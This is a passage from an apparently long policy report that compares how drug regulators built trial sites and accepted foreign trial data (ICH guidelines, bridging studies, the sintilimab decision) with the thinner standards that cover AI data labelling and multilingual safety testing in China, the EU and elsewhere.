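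At least some of the sites were still in use when the next malaria vaccine, R21, went through a phase III trial. The trial included 4,800 children in Burkina Faso, Kenya, Mali and Tanzania, and Wellcome, a charity that funds medical research, put the vaccine's efficacy at up to 78%. Three of the trial's five sites, Nanoro, Kilifi and Bagamoyo, had belonged to MCTA. Not all the credit belongs to MCTA, because Kilifi had been a major research centre long before 2006.

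### Europe's regional networks

EDCTP has supported African research for longer and on a larger scale. It is a partnership of 14 European and 16 African countries, with European Union funding. Its second programme, launched in 2014, had awarded about €753 million by the end of 2020. Of this, 84% went to clinical studies, 10% (about €76 million) to research capacity, and the rest to fellowships. Research capacity includes ethics committees, regulators and regional networks.

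*Strengthening capacity for clinical research in sub-Saharan Africa* (2021) reports that by 2021 the second programme had supported 171 fellows and 232 postgraduate trainees and given short training to 9,628 people. Its work covered 39 countries. The short-training figure is approximate, since EDCTP's own review of the years to 2020 gives both 9,956 and 9,091. It also counts people who attended and doesn't show how many still work on trials.

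The four regional networks started in 2009 and 2010. Stronger institutions were supposed to help weaker ones in the same region with training, laboratories and grant applications. *EDCTP regional networks of excellence* (Miiro, Ouwe Missi Oukem-Boyer and colleagues, 2013) reports the results as of the end of 2011.

| Network | Region | People on short courses | Sites upgraded | Extra money raised |
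|---|---|---|---|---|
| CANTAM | Central Africa | 83 | 4 | €1.2 million |
| EACCR | East Africa | 169 | 19 | €1.4 million |
| TESA | Southern Africa | 539 | 10 | €20.0 million |
| WANETAM | West Africa | 175 | 3 | €1.7 million |

More than four-fifths of the extra money went to TESA, a network led by South Africa that included some of the continent's strongest universities. The other three networks raised less than EDCTP and its partners had originally given them. The table is therefore better evidence of where research was already strong than of how well the model works in countries with little research. People who led or worked for the networks wrote the paper.

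In 2016 EDCTP gave each network about €3 million more for three years, and in 2019 it commissioned an outside review. *Mid-Term Independent Evaluation of the EDCTP Regional Networks 2017-2020* (Ghannem, Mugwagwa and colleagues, 2019) found real progress in training, laboratory quality and cooperation between African institutions. It also found late starts, slow transfers of money and partners, some of them European, that did little. Funding was small, at about €63,000 a year per institution if the three-year total of €12 million is divided evenly among the 63 institutions.

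Some problems were beyond the networks' control. The East African network put its new centre for neglected diseases in Sudan, where political instability and banking problems delayed the work. After the centre's leader resigned, the network decided to move coordination to Kenya. In West Africa, every country had an ethics committee, but the evaluators could not be sure that the committees had the competence that Good Clinical Practice (GCP) requires. Training committee members is one of the cheaper remedies. In Uganda, a project costing just under €300,000 trained more than 300 committee members, administrators and heads of institutions, and gave the country's oversight bodies a shared computer system.

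The evaluation also records doubts about who benefits. One member of the Central African network warned that strong institutions might "give crumbs to the weak institutions and perpetuate themselves in power". Others said that scientists who completed their training often could not find a position in their home countries.

Members rated their network's readiness to sustain itself at an average of 43% in Central and East Africa and 50% in West Africa. EDCTP's staff, advisers and other stakeholders gave the networks an average of 37%. These are opinions from people who mostly stood to gain from more funding, and the evaluators consulted network members and EDCTP while drafting their recommendations. Still, members have little reason to understate their network's achievements, so average ratings of 50% or lower after about a decade are informative.

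### Learning by running trials

Many sites gained their skills mainly by taking part in one trial after another. PanACEA, a consortium of African and European institutions that tests tuberculosis drugs, ran a trial of four new drug combinations at three sites in Tanzania and four institutes in South Africa, according to *Effect of seven anti-tuberculosis treatment regimens on sputum microbiome*. Staff had to collect sputum from each patient every week for 12 weeks and grow bacteria from it, because the main result was the time until two weekly samples in a row showed no growth. One missed visit or contaminated culture could make that time uncertain. *Analysis of time-to-positivity data in tuberculosis treatment studies* reports that only one combination, with a high dose of the standard drug rifampicin, clearly beat the usual treatment.

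Kibong'oto Infectious Diseases Hospital, in Tanzania, recruited patients for PanACEA trials and retained a very high proportion of them. It then planned its own trial to test whether a cheap drug, N-acetylcysteine, reduces the side effects of tuberculosis treatment. *Protocol for a feasibility randomized controlled trial* lists setting up a permanent trial unit as one of the study's aims.

Three Tanzanian institutes, in Mbeya, Moshi and Mwanza, belonged to EDCTP's East African network in 2011. *Protocol for a phase 2, partially blinded, randomized trial*, published in January 2026, lists all three among the 22 sites of a newer tuberculosis trial. They were already among the network's leading members, so this doesn't prove that the network is the reason they were included. Thirteen of the 22 sites are in South Africa.

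In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the non-profit Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative tested treatments for sleeping sickness in hospitals that already treated the disease. *How Clinical Research Can Contribute to Strengthening Health Systems* reports that doctors, nurses and technicians passed on what they had learned to colleagues in their own and other hospitals. A hospital that already treats patients can also use a better laboratory after the trial ends.

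Trial sites can be prepared quickly where much of the necessary capacity already exists. *Enhancing Clinical Trial Sites in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* describes a programme that got four sites in Asia and Africa ready for phase III vaccine trials in under seven months during the COVID-19 pandemic. All four went on to run COVID-19 studies. *COVID-19 site readiness initiative* reports that 21 of 22 sites in Latin America were ready within four months, while the other still needed a regulator's certificate. Both programmes chose sites that already had substantial capacity, and the Latin American one selected its 22 from 34 that it assessed.

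### The commercial route

Drug companies spread their trials much faster by going to countries that needed less preparation. From the 1990s they hired contract research organizations to run a growing share of late-stage trials in Eastern Europe, and later in India and China. These countries had large city hospitals, plenty of trained doctors, lower costs and many patients who had received little treatment. They were also future markets for the drugs. In 2005 India dropped a rule that had kept foreign companies' trials there a stage behind those elsewhere, and the number of trials rose quickly. China sped up its approvals in the late 2010s and is now one of the two largest hosts of new trials, although Chinese companies run many of them.

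Oversight often lagged behind. Critics argued that poor patients couldn't freely refuse a trial if it was their only way to see a specialist or get a modern drug, and that doctors paid for each patient they enrolled had a reason to play down the risks. In India's best-known scandal, PATH, the non-profit that also ran the Malaria Vaccine Initiative, gave a cervical cancer vaccine to thousands of girls in two states. The government stopped the study in 2010 after several deaths. Investigators found that the vaccine probably hadn't caused the deaths, but also that hostel wardens had signed consent forms for many of the girls. India tightened its rules in 2013, including those on compensation for injuries. The number of new trials fell sharply, and some foreign sponsors left.

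Contract research organizations go where a trial will be quick and the results will help sell a drug. They had little reason to build a laboratory for malaria trials in rural Burkina Faso, so charities and governments had to pay for one. Some researchers now want to attract more commercial trials to Africa. *Unlocking the potential of Contract Research Organizations in Africa's clinical trials ecosystem* points to well-trained English-speaking researchers and to hospitals eager to take part. Commercial trials could help pay a site's staff between publicly funded ones, but they would probably go first to the cities that already have most of the capacity.

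### Why sites lapse

After all this work, Africa still hosts only a small share of the world's trials, though it bears more than 20% of the world's disease burden. *Overcoming Vaccine Inequities and Research Gaps in Africa* puts the share at 2% before COVID-19, and other common estimates are closer to 4%. South Africa accounts for 47.3% of the trials in sub-Saharan Africa, according to *A landscape analysis of clinical trials and infant clinical trials*.

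A trial funds a site only while the trial is running. Between trials, the site still has to pay its data manager, service its machines and renew its staff's training in good clinical practice. People with trial experience can easily find jobs with drug companies, contract research organizations, charities or the government, and a site that loses its coordinator may have to train another before it can bid for new work. *Equity in international health research collaborations in Africa* describes laboratory equipment that sits almost unused after its project ends, and machines worth thousands of dollars that institutions abandon because they can't afford repairs. Hospitals have little money of their own to cover these costs. *Bridging the gap* reports that, outside internationally funded studies, clinicians get almost no paid time to learn research.

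Researchers at these sites also struggle to start their own trials. Foreign research networks often design the study, write the procedures and manage the data from abroad, as *Decolonising global health* points out for HIV trials. Local researchers carry out the plan but may not learn how to make one, so they have to wait for the next sponsor.

A malaria site can lose its purpose when malaria declines, because a vaccine trial needs enough cases to show whether the vaccine works. Some of MCTA's sites were among the first to see such a decline. Ogutu and colleagues therefore advise sites to study several diseases and to do other kinds of research. Some of the RTS,S sites explored becoming national reference laboratories, which would give them work and perhaps an income when no trial was running.

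Studying more diseases doesn't help a trial site much if the same foreign government pays for most of the studies. In January 2025 the United States froze its foreign aid and ordered projects funded by its aid agency, USAID, to stop work, including trials that had already enrolled patients. In South Africa, women testing a vaginal ring to prevent HIV still had the rings in their bodies when the order came. A group of researchers from eight African countries lost the money for HIV vaccine trials they were about to begin.

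In May the US National Institutes of Health, a major funder of HIV and tuberculosis research in Africa, announced that it would stop issuing new subawards to foreign institutions until it had a different system. American universities had commonly used subawards to pay their partners abroad. The cuts hit South Africa especially hard because many of its trials depended on American money. Its sites had the experienced staff, accredited laboratories and steady flow of studies that EDCTP's other networks were still trying to build, but they could not keep all their staff without that income.

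## How did regulators come to accept trial data from other countries?

Drug regulators used to accept mainly trial results from patients in their own country. Before the 1990s, a company that had tested a drug in Europe often had to repeat much of the testing in Japan before it could sell the drug there. Repeating the tests took years and put more patients through an experiment whose outcome was largely known.

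In April 1990, regulators and drug industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States met in Brussels to change this, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Regulations Impacting the Pharma Industry* (2010). They formed what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Its founders wanted to eliminate differences between the three markets' technical requirements, according to *ICH* by BfArM, Germany's drug regulator. The FDA, the US drug regulator, lists preventing duplicate trials among ICH's aims and says ICH has produced about 70 guidelines.

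### From draft to national rule

RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, describes a formal procedure of five steps:

1. An expert working group agrees on a draft.
2. ICH's assembly confirms that there is enough scientific consensus, and its regulators adopt the draft.
3. Each regulator publishes the draft at home and collects comments.
4. The regulators adopt a final version.
5. Each regulator puts it into effect under its own country's rules.

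Companies help write the drafts, but only regulators adopt the final version. According to ISPE's *ICH Quality Guidelines*, member regulators must implement it, and people outside ICH can also comment, usually through an industry association.

E5, the guideline on foreign clinical data, took about 18 months to go from draft to use in Europe. According to EMA's *Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (1998), consultation ran from March to June 1997, and the guideline was approved in March 1998 and came into operation that September.

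ICH can't make law. In the United States, the FDA adopts its guidelines as non-binding guidance, although separate regulations require consent, ethical review and access for inspectors. The European Union made compliance with Good Clinical Practice (GCP) a legal duty in 2001.

### What Good Clinical Practice requires

ICH completed its GCP guideline, E6, in 1996. The guideline divides responsibility for a trial among three parties. An independent ethics committee approves the trial and keeps it under review. The investigator obtains each participant's free and informed consent, follows the trial plan and promptly reports serious harm. The sponsor, usually a drug company, chooses qualified investigators, supplies the drug, monitors the sites and passes on safety information.

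All three must keep records that let an outsider reconstruct what happened. If the final report gives a patient's blood pressure in week eight, an inspector should be able to find the original reading at the clinic, the name of the person who took it and the reason for any correction.

This became expensive. Many sponsors sent monitors to check every number in the trial database against the patients' files, even numbers that could hardly affect the result. ICH encouraged a more selective approach in 2016 and adopted a rewritten guideline on 6 January 2025. The FDA published it that September.

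Under the revision, sponsors should decide at the design stage which errors could hurt participants or change the trial's conclusion, and concentrate their checks on those. They should also avoid collecting data they don't need. ICH separated the general principles from the detailed instructions to make the details easier to update, and added more guidance on electronic records. The basic duties on consent, ethical review and records are the same as in 1996, so Sidley Austin's *US FDA's Adoption of ICH E6(R3) Good Clinical Practice* (2025) overstates the change a little when it calls the revision "a paradigm shift".

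### When a drug needs a bridging study

Even when good records show that a trial in Ohio was honest, the drug may work differently in Osaka. ICH's *Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (1998), the E5 guideline, sorts the possible reasons into intrinsic and extrinsic factors. Intrinsic factors are traits of the patient, such as genes, age, body weight and kidney function. Extrinsic factors come from the setting and include diet, smoking, medical practice, how doctors define the disease and how carefully they run trials.

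These factors affect some drugs more than others. A drug is more likely to behave differently in a new population if a small change in dose has a large effect, or if the body breaks it down mainly through one enzyme that varies genetically. The enzyme CYP2C19, for example, barely works in nearly a fifth of Japanese people but in only 2% to 5% of Europeans. Drugs that the body hardly breaks down, and that are safe over a wide range of doses, tend to work similarly across populations.

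A regulator first checks whether the foreign trials meet its own standards. If they do, it should ask only for the extra data it needs to apply the results to its own population. These data may come from a bridging study, a small trial in the new region.

| Situation | What the regulator would normally need |
|---|---|
| The drug is insensitive, and medical practice and trial conduct are similar | No bridging study |
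| The drug is sensitive, but the populations are similar and related drugs are well known in both | No bridging study |
| The drug is sensitive and the populations differ, but medical practice is similar and the type of drug is familiar | A controlled study of a short-term effect, such as blood pressure |
| The dose is in doubt, the type of drug is unfamiliar, medical practice differs, or the regulator has little experience with trials from that region | A controlled clinical trial, often comparing several doses |

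Safety may need a larger study. ICH estimates that detecting a serious side effect that occurs in about 1% of patients generally takes about 300 people. The chance of seeing at least one case among 300 is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

With 100 people, it would be only 63%.

Fexofenadine, an allergy drug sold as Allegra, was one of the first drugs to reach Japan by this route. The body excretes most of it unchanged, and it is safe over a wide range of doses, so it was fairly insensitive to ethnic factors by ICH's criteria. Japan still wanted a bridging study, which E5 allows when a regulator is new to relying on foreign data.

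American trials had tested doses from 20 to 240 mg twice a day for four weeks in people with chronic hives. In the Japanese study, just over 200 patients took 10, 60 or 120 mg twice a day for one week. The two higher doses relieved symptoms better than the lowest, much as in the American trials. Japan could therefore rely on the foreign results for much of the remaining evidence, and in 2000 it approved 60 mg twice a day, a dose also used in the United States.

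AI researchers have no equivalent of E5's list of properties to predict when English safety training will carry over to another language.

Bridging had a serious drawback because the second region had to wait for the first. Fexofenadine reached Japan four years after its first American approval. Bridging studies also tend to be small, so they can miss important differences.

### One trial across several regions

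ICH's *General Principles for Planning and Design of Multi-Regional Clinical Trials* (2017), known as E17, recommends that a company run one trial in several regions at once, following a single plan. Regulators agree in advance on the main outcome, the comparison treatment and the analysis. The company can then apply for approval in all the regions at about the same time, rather than one after another.

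This takes a lot of standardisation. Death means the same thing everywhere, but patients in different cultures may use a pain scale differently, and doctors may admit people to hospital for different reasons. ICH advises sponsors to validate such measures in every region, train staff in the same way before the trial starts and use a central laboratory where possible. Translated forms also need checking, for example by translating them back into the original language.

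The sponsor also has to decide how many patients each region should contribute. ICH discusses five approaches:

| Approach | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the region's size and number of patients | Some regions may have too few patients to analyse, or none |
| Equal numbers from each region | Recruitment may become very slow |
| Enough to show that a region retains a set share of the overall effect | Impractical if many regions demand it |
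| Enough for a statistically significant result in every region | The trial may become impossibly large |
| A fixed minimum per region | The minimum is often arbitrary |

ICH recommends a balance between the first two. The problem with the third becomes clear from a rule that Japan's health ministry suggested in 2007. It wanted at least an 80% chance that the effect measured in Japanese patients would be at least half the effect in the whole trial. If the drug truly works equally well everywhere, the share of patients that a region must supply is

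$$f = \frac{1}{\left(\frac{(1-k)(z_\alpha+z_\beta)}{z_\gamma}\right)^2 + k(2-k)}$$

Here $k$ is the share of the effect that the region must retain, in this case 0.5. The other values are 1.96 for the usual threshold of statistical significance, 1.28 for a trial with a 90% chance of detecting the overall effect, and 0.84 for the 80% chance. Japan would therefore need about 22% of the patients, and at most four regions could each have that share.

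The main analysis covers all patients together. The sponsor then checks whether the regions are consistent, which ICH defines as having no "clinically relevant differences" in the treatment's effect. ICH doesn't require every region to show a significant benefit, because regional results vary by chance. Suppose a drug works equally well everywhere, five regions each supply a fifth of the patients, and the trial again has a 90% chance of detecting the overall effect. The chance that the drug looks worse than the placebo in at least one region is then about 32%.

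If a difference between regions looks large enough to need explaining, the sponsor first examines factors it had expected to matter, such as how ill patients were at the start. A drug that works best in severe cases will seem to work better in a region where patients see a doctor late. The sponsor then looks for explanations it had not anticipated, and checks whether they make biological sense and whether other trials show the same pattern.

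PLATO, an earlier trial of the heart drug ticagrelor, shows how uncertain this can be. Among more than 18,000 patients in 43 countries, ticagrelor reduced heart attacks, strokes and deaths from vascular causes by 16% compared with an older drug, but in the United States, patients on ticagrelor did worse than those on the older drug. The best explanation was that American doctors prescribed much higher doses of aspirin alongside it. In 2011 the FDA approved ticagrelor with a warning against taking it with more than 100 mg of aspirin a day. The explanation is plausible, but investigators found it after seeing the results, so the difference may have been due to chance.

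### The sintilimab case

The Chinese company Innovent Biologics and its American partner, Eli Lilly, tested how far the FDA would go in accepting foreign data. They applied to sell sintilimab, which helps the immune system attack tumours, for a common type of lung cancer. Their evidence came from ORIENT-11, a trial of 397 patients, all in China.

The drug clearly had an effect. According to *FDA Opening Remarks* (Singh, 2022), patients who took it with chemotherapy went a median of 8.9 months before their cancer grew or they died, compared with 5.0 months for patients who took a placebo with chemotherapy. The hazard ratio was 0.48, meaning that at any given time these events happened at just under half the rate in the drug group as in the placebo group.

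US regulations allow approval based only on foreign data if the data apply to American patients and medical practice, the investigators have recognised competence, and the FDA can validate the data by inspection or other means. The FDA can apply these conditions flexibly, for instance when patients have no good alternative.

The FDA's best objection was that ORIENT-11 compared sintilimab plus chemotherapy with chemotherapy alone. In August 2018, the agency had given full approval to a similar drug, pembrolizumab, in combination with chemotherapy. Longer follow-up of the trial behind that decision found a median survival of 22 months, against 10.6 months on chemotherapy alone. American doctors would no longer have put patients in a group that got only chemotherapy. China didn't approve the pembrolizumab combination until March 2019, so chemotherapy alone was still normal care there when ORIENT-11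 began. ORIENT-11 also wasn't designed to test whether sintilimab helps people live longer.

The inspections were less conclusive. The FDA visited two of the 48 sites and found that both investigators had underreported side effects and other medicines patients were taking, according to The Cancer Letter's *In a 14:1 vote, ODAC nixes a PD-1 drug developed in China*. That is a reason for concern, but two sites are too few to judge the other 46.

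The FDA also objected that the patients were younger than American patients, smoked less and were all Chinese. This was probably its weakest objection. Its own analyses had given mixed results on whether such drugs work equally well in Chinese and American patients, and it acknowledged that minorities were underrepresented in drug trials generally.

Innovent and Lilly had some reason to feel misled. In 2019 Richard Pazdur, the FDA's head of cancer drugs, said at a conference that the agency would accept data from China alone if the quality was good. He described how a company could copy an existing lung cancer trial at little risk. By 2022 he argued that newer survival results and public demand for diverse trials had changed the situation. He also noted that a conference remark isn't policy and that the companies could have consulted the FDA while planning their trial.

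On 10 February 2022 the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 to require more trials. The day before, Lilly had offered a price 40% below that of similar drugs, but the FDA isn't allowed to consider price. It rejected the application in March, according to Healio's *FDA rejects sintilimab with chemotherapy for non-small cell lung cancer* (2022).

Drugs tested in China could still be approved in the United States after the decision. Pazdur had said that the FDA might be more flexible about cancers more common in Asia. In October 2023 it approved toripalimab, a Chinese drug of the same type, for cancer of the upper throat, based on trials in China, Taiwan and Singapore.

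### Inspections and the dispute over Chinese data

These decisions matter more as trials move to China. Between 2015 and 2024, China's share of the world's early drug development programmes rose from 8.0% to 32.3%, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Ethical Challenges of Developing New Drugs Overseas*.

After three deaths in separate gene therapy trials in China, US lawmakers asked the FDA to reject Chinese data unless it had recently audited the trial site. The agency's response in September 2026 was milder: it plans to publish more inspection findings and has hired more inspectors abroad, including in China, according to BioSpace's *FDA raises bar for foreign site inspections as China trials surge*. The FDA's *Good Clinical Practices Are Not Optional* (2026), by four senior officials, explains that foreign sites cost more to inspect and that surprise visits there are harder to arrange.

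Sometimes inspectors can't get into a trial site at all. In November 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP publicised one such case in *FDA Blocked from Inspecting Clinical Trial Site at a Chinese Military Hospital*. However good a hospital's work is, a foreign regulator can make little use of data it can't check.

### How China and other countries joined

ICH began with members from only three rich markets. It became a non-profit association under Swiss law in October 2015 (ICH, 2021) and opened membership to other regulators. Brazil and South Korea joined in 2016, and China in 2017.

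China had serious problems with its own trial data at the time. In July 2015 its regulator told companies to check the trials behind more than 1,600 pending applications and threatened to punish those that submitted false data. The companies withdrew most of the applications. This shows that they had little confidence in their records, but it doesn't prove that most of the applications were fraudulent, since some were probably just incomplete. In 2018 China issued its own rules for accepting foreign data, so foreign companies could also avoid repeating trials there.

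ICH had 25 members and 43 observers by June 2026, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026). Some members are industry associations. Egypt was the first African member, according to Citeline's *Egyptian Agency Becomes First ICH Member From Africa, Get Rights To USP*, and Nigeria and South Africa followed in November 2025. A regulator must implement at least three basic guidelines, including the one on GCP, before it can join, according to SBE News (2025). South Africa had hosted international trials for decades before it joined, so trial sites there could follow the rules long before the country could vote on them.

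### Joint reviews in Africa

Many African regulators have few specialists, and a trial in seven countries may need seven separate approvals. In 2006 the World Health Organization (WHO) helped set up the African Vaccine Regulatory Forum, which brings regulators and ethics committees together to review a trial. They discuss one application and send the sponsor a common list of questions, and each country then makes its own decision. Countries used joint reviews for trials of a meningitis vaccine and of the malaria vaccine RTS,S.

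Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began a similar scheme for approving medicines in 2013, and several neighbouring countries later joined. One country's experts write the main assessment, others check it, and each country decides for itself whether to approve the drug.

The African Medicines Agency is meant to do this across the continent. The African Union adopted the treaty creating the agency in 2019, and enough countries had ratified it by November 2021 for it to take effect. The agency, based in Rwanda, appointed its first director general in 2025. It can coordinate joint reviews and inspections, which could let a country such as Liberia, whose new regulator struggled to oversee the Ebola trials, borrow expertise. But it doesn't replace national regulators, so a sponsor may still have to wait for the slowest national office.

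### Rules written by rich countries

Patients, university researchers and poor countries had little say in the original GCP guideline. In 2005 the American physician David Grimes and his colleagues called it a "bronze standard" in *The Lancet*. They objected that ICH had relied on informal consensus and cited no evidence that its requirements improved trials.

The burden is greatest for trials that won't lead to a product to sell. A university comparing two cheap, old malaria drugs may face much the same paperwork as a company testing a new molecule, but has no future sales to cover the cost. If the paperwork makes the trial too expensive to run, doctors will keep choosing between the drugs without good evidence, which also harms patients.

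Britain's RECOVERY trial showed in 2020 that a large trial could be much simpler. Hospitals filled in short forms, and much of the follow-up data came from routine health records. Within about three months, the trial found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among COVID-19 patients on ventilators by about a third. The linked records of Britain's national health service made the trial much easier to run, so a country without such records couldn't simply copy the design.

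Under the 2025 revision of GCP, sponsors should match their checks to the risks, which addresses part of the criticism. How much this helps will depend on sponsors and inspectors. A company that fears rejection may keep checking everything, and contract research organizations earn money from those checks.

WHO's guidance on best practices for clinical trials, published in September 2024, covers trials of all kinds, including those run by universities and health services. It calls for simple designs, the inclusion of groups that trials often leave out, such as pregnant women, and funding to keep trial sites running between studies. It was written with poorer countries in mind. WHO can't enforce it by refusing to approve a sponsor's drug.

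### Why companies complied

Companies followed these rules mainly because they couldn't sell a drug without approval. A company doesn't need American permission to run a trial abroad, as the FDA explains in its training material, so the agency has little direct power over a hospital in Suzhou. It has influence because the company wants to use the results in an American application. If a company expects to sell $500 million of a drug a year in the United States, every day of delay costs it about $1.4 million in sales, much more than extra training or monitoring at one site would cost.

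Companies pass this pressure on to the sites. The law firm Goodwin, in *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil and Oversight Tools on Global Clinical Trial Data* (2026), advises developers to consider whether the FDA will be able to inspect a site before choosing to use it. A hospital that wants trials therefore has a reason to keep good records even if its own government never checks them.

AI labs face much less pressure of this kind. In most countries, a lab can release a chatbot that speaks Hausa without telling a regulator whether anyone judged its answers, or who did.

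Control over market access gives regulators of large markets the most leverage. If a small country demands its own bridging study, a company may decide not to sell the drug there. Small countries that share reviews are more attractive as a group, because one application can open several markets.

University researchers often have no product to sell, but they need to publish. In 2005 leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered publicly before enrolling patients. The number of trials on the main American registry rose by 73% in about five months, from roughly 13,000 to 23,000.

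## Which standards cover raters, labels and multilingual safety tests?

AI labs have a mixture of technical standards, laws and voluntary promises, but only some of these cover the people who label data or the languages in which a lab tests its model. Human feedback has no equivalent of the international guideline that regulators in many countries use to inspect drug trials.

| Document | Who wrote it | Does it bind labs? | Who checks |
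|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 5259 (data quality) and 42001 (AI management) | Experts from national standards bodies | No | Private certifiers, if the lab pays them |
| GB/T 45674 (labelling) and 45654 (safety of AI services) | Chinese agencies, companies and universities | Not formally, but they support a compulsory registration | Cyberspace Administration of China |
| EU AI Act | EU legislators | Yes | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |
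| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Independent experts chosen by the EU | No, but following it is a way to comply with the Act | AI Office |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | The US standards agency | No | Nobody |
| White House accord of September 2026 | The US government and six companies | No | Auditors that the companies hire |
| Sourcing guidelines for data work | Partnership on AI, a non-profit | No | Nobody |

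### International standards on data quality

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish their AI standards jointly. Part 4 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024) deals most directly with raters. Its chapter on labelling covers instructions, roles, tools, task assignment, and how to check and revise the results. Part 4 also recommends that organisations protect annotators' health and well-being, which few technical standards mention. But its approaches are general, meant for organisations of every type and size, from a hospital labelling X-rays to a lab collecting preference data.

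A lab that wants a certificate must meet the management requirements in Part 3. SGS's *ISO/IEC 5259-3 Certification* advertises one certification service. However, Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) doesn't define a detailed process, methods or metrics. The lab sets its own targets, and the certifier checks that it has a system for meeting them. A lab could probably pass with either one rater or three for every Hausa answer.

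ISO also has a standard for projects that annotate collections of text, ISO 24635-1 (*Language resource management corpus annotation project management core model*). It covers training and testing raters and making their labels consistent, but leaves the choice of method to the project.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI as a whole. Its guidance includes documenting how data was labelled and what expertise staff have. A lab can leave out some of the listed controls if it justifies this in writing. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. A certificate is reasonable evidence that somebody is responsible for data quality, but very weak evidence that the safety labels in any particular language are correct.

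### China's rules for raters

China has the most specific rules. Its market regulator (SAMR) and standards agency (SAC) issued *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), or GB/T 45674, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It explicitly covers preference data, and its appendix includes worked examples. In one, the bad answer to a request to describe Beijing for a visitor advises going to Nanjing instead.

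The letters "GB/T" mark a recommended standard, so a lab can't be fined just for departing from it. Its influence comes from China's registration system. A company must register a generative AI service before offering it to the Chinese public (Sun, 2026, *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*). The application includes a safety self-assessment of more than 100 pages. By the end of 2025, 748 services had registered, and another 435 applications or features built on registered models had completed a separate filing. Companies that skip or fail registration face fines, suspension or removal from app stores.

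The self-assessment covers 31 risks listed in GB/T 45654, the companion standard on the safety of AI services (SAMR and SAC, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). An appendix to the standard recommends how many test questions a lab should have for each risk.

| Group of risks | Risks | Examples | Test questions per risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subverting state power, harming the national image, promoting violence | 50 | 400 |
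| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or health | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, leaking trade secrets | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, loss of privacy | 20 | 140 |
| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers | 20 | 40 |

The list covers many harms that any country would recognise, such as dangers to health, which would include the toxic products that a model recommended in Hausa. It also covers political speech that most democracies protect.

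### What a lab must do under the labelling standard

Suppose a Chinese lab is collecting 50,000 comparisons in Mandarin and wants to follow GB/T 45674.

1. It trains its raters and then examines them on the law, the labelling rules, the tools, data security and their ability to recognise risks. Only those who pass may work. The lab repeats the training and the exam periodically, and whenever the rules change substantially.
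2. It makes sure that the data covers all the main risks. It should have at least 200 safety items for each, or 6,200 for 31 risks.
3. One person labels each safety item and a different person reviews it. If several raters disagree about an item, an arbitrator decides and keeps a record.
4. Somebody who didn't work on the batch checks a random sample. Software can make a first pass, but a person must then check a sample of its results.
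5. If more than 5% of the safety items fail, which here means more than 310, the lab throws the batch away.
6. For every correction, it records the old and new labels, who made them and when.

Safety items should also make up at least 3% of labels. That is only 1,500 here, fewer than the minimum of 200 per risk requires. The 3% minimum is higher only when a dataset has more than about 207,000 items. Both minimums are recommendations even within the standard, while the separate reviewer and the 5% limit are requirements.

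None of this is very expensive. If labelling and reviewing each take six minutes per item, 6,200 items need 1,240 hours of work. That would cost $9,300 at the $7.50 an hour that Outlier offers Telugu speakers, or $62,000 at $50 an hour.

A 5% failure limit and the roughly 73% agreement among OpenAI's raters in 2022 measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that the limit is stricter. OpenAI's raters independently chose the best answer, while a Chinese reviewer checks another person's finished work, including whether the preferred answer is free of the listed risks. Checking is easier, and seeing the first rater's choice makes agreement more likely. A low failure rate could also mean that the reviewers are careless.

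The requirements became easier to meet during drafting. *Cybersecurity Technology* (SAMR and SAC, 2024), the draft of the labelling standard, required safety items to make up at least 30% of fine-tuning labels. It also encouraged labs to use Chinese-made labelling platforms and barred anyone from holding more than one role in a task. The final version drops the preference for Chinese platforms and only bars people from reviewing tasks they labelled. The number of named drafting organisations rose from three to 41, many of them companies that build or sell AI. Industry pressure may explain the looser requirements, although the 30% minimum would also have been impractical for a lab whose labels mostly concern coding or mathematics.

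### What a lab must do under the testing standard

Now suppose the lab offers its chatbot in Mandarin, English and Uyghur. GB/T 45654 requires at least 90% of sampled answers to be free of all 31 risks. To test this, its appendix describes three banks of questions:

- at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks
- at least 500 that the model should refuse
- at least 500 that it should *not* refuse, including 20 each on 13 subjects such as China's political system, customs, history, gender and health

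Each bank must cover every language the service supports, which is the clearest provision on multilingual safety testing in these documents. The lab should update all three banks at least once a month. The third bank can also detect a model that refuses harmless questions. It has a political purpose too, because a lab can't comply by having its model refuse to discuss China's system at all.

But the appendix is "for reference", and it doesn't specify how many questions each language needs or who should write them. A lab could machine-translate 50 questions into Uyghur and keep the rest in Mandarin and English. The 90% pass mark applies to the whole sample. Suppose the lab samples 1,000 answers, 950 in Mandarin and English and 50 in Uyghur. If 2% of the first group and *all* the Uyghur answers are unsafe, the lab has 69 unsafe answers and a pass rate of

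$$1 - \frac{0.02 \times 950 + 50}{1000} = 93.1\%$$

The service passes even though it is unsafe whenever someone writes in Uyghur. A separate pass mark for each language would prevent this and require only larger samples for the smaller languages.

Registration also covers only services offered to the public in China. A Chinese lab that releases a Hausa chatbot in Nigeria doesn't need to register it or test it in Hausa.

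### Europe's law and its missing standards

The EU's AI Act has a better provision on local knowledge, but it applies to fewer systems. Article 10 covers high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides which emergency patients to treat first. Developers must manage and document how they label data, and their datasets must reflect the geographical and behavioural setting where people will use the system. A hospital in Malta could reasonably ask whether the developer of a triage system had used any data from Maltese patients, or in Maltese.

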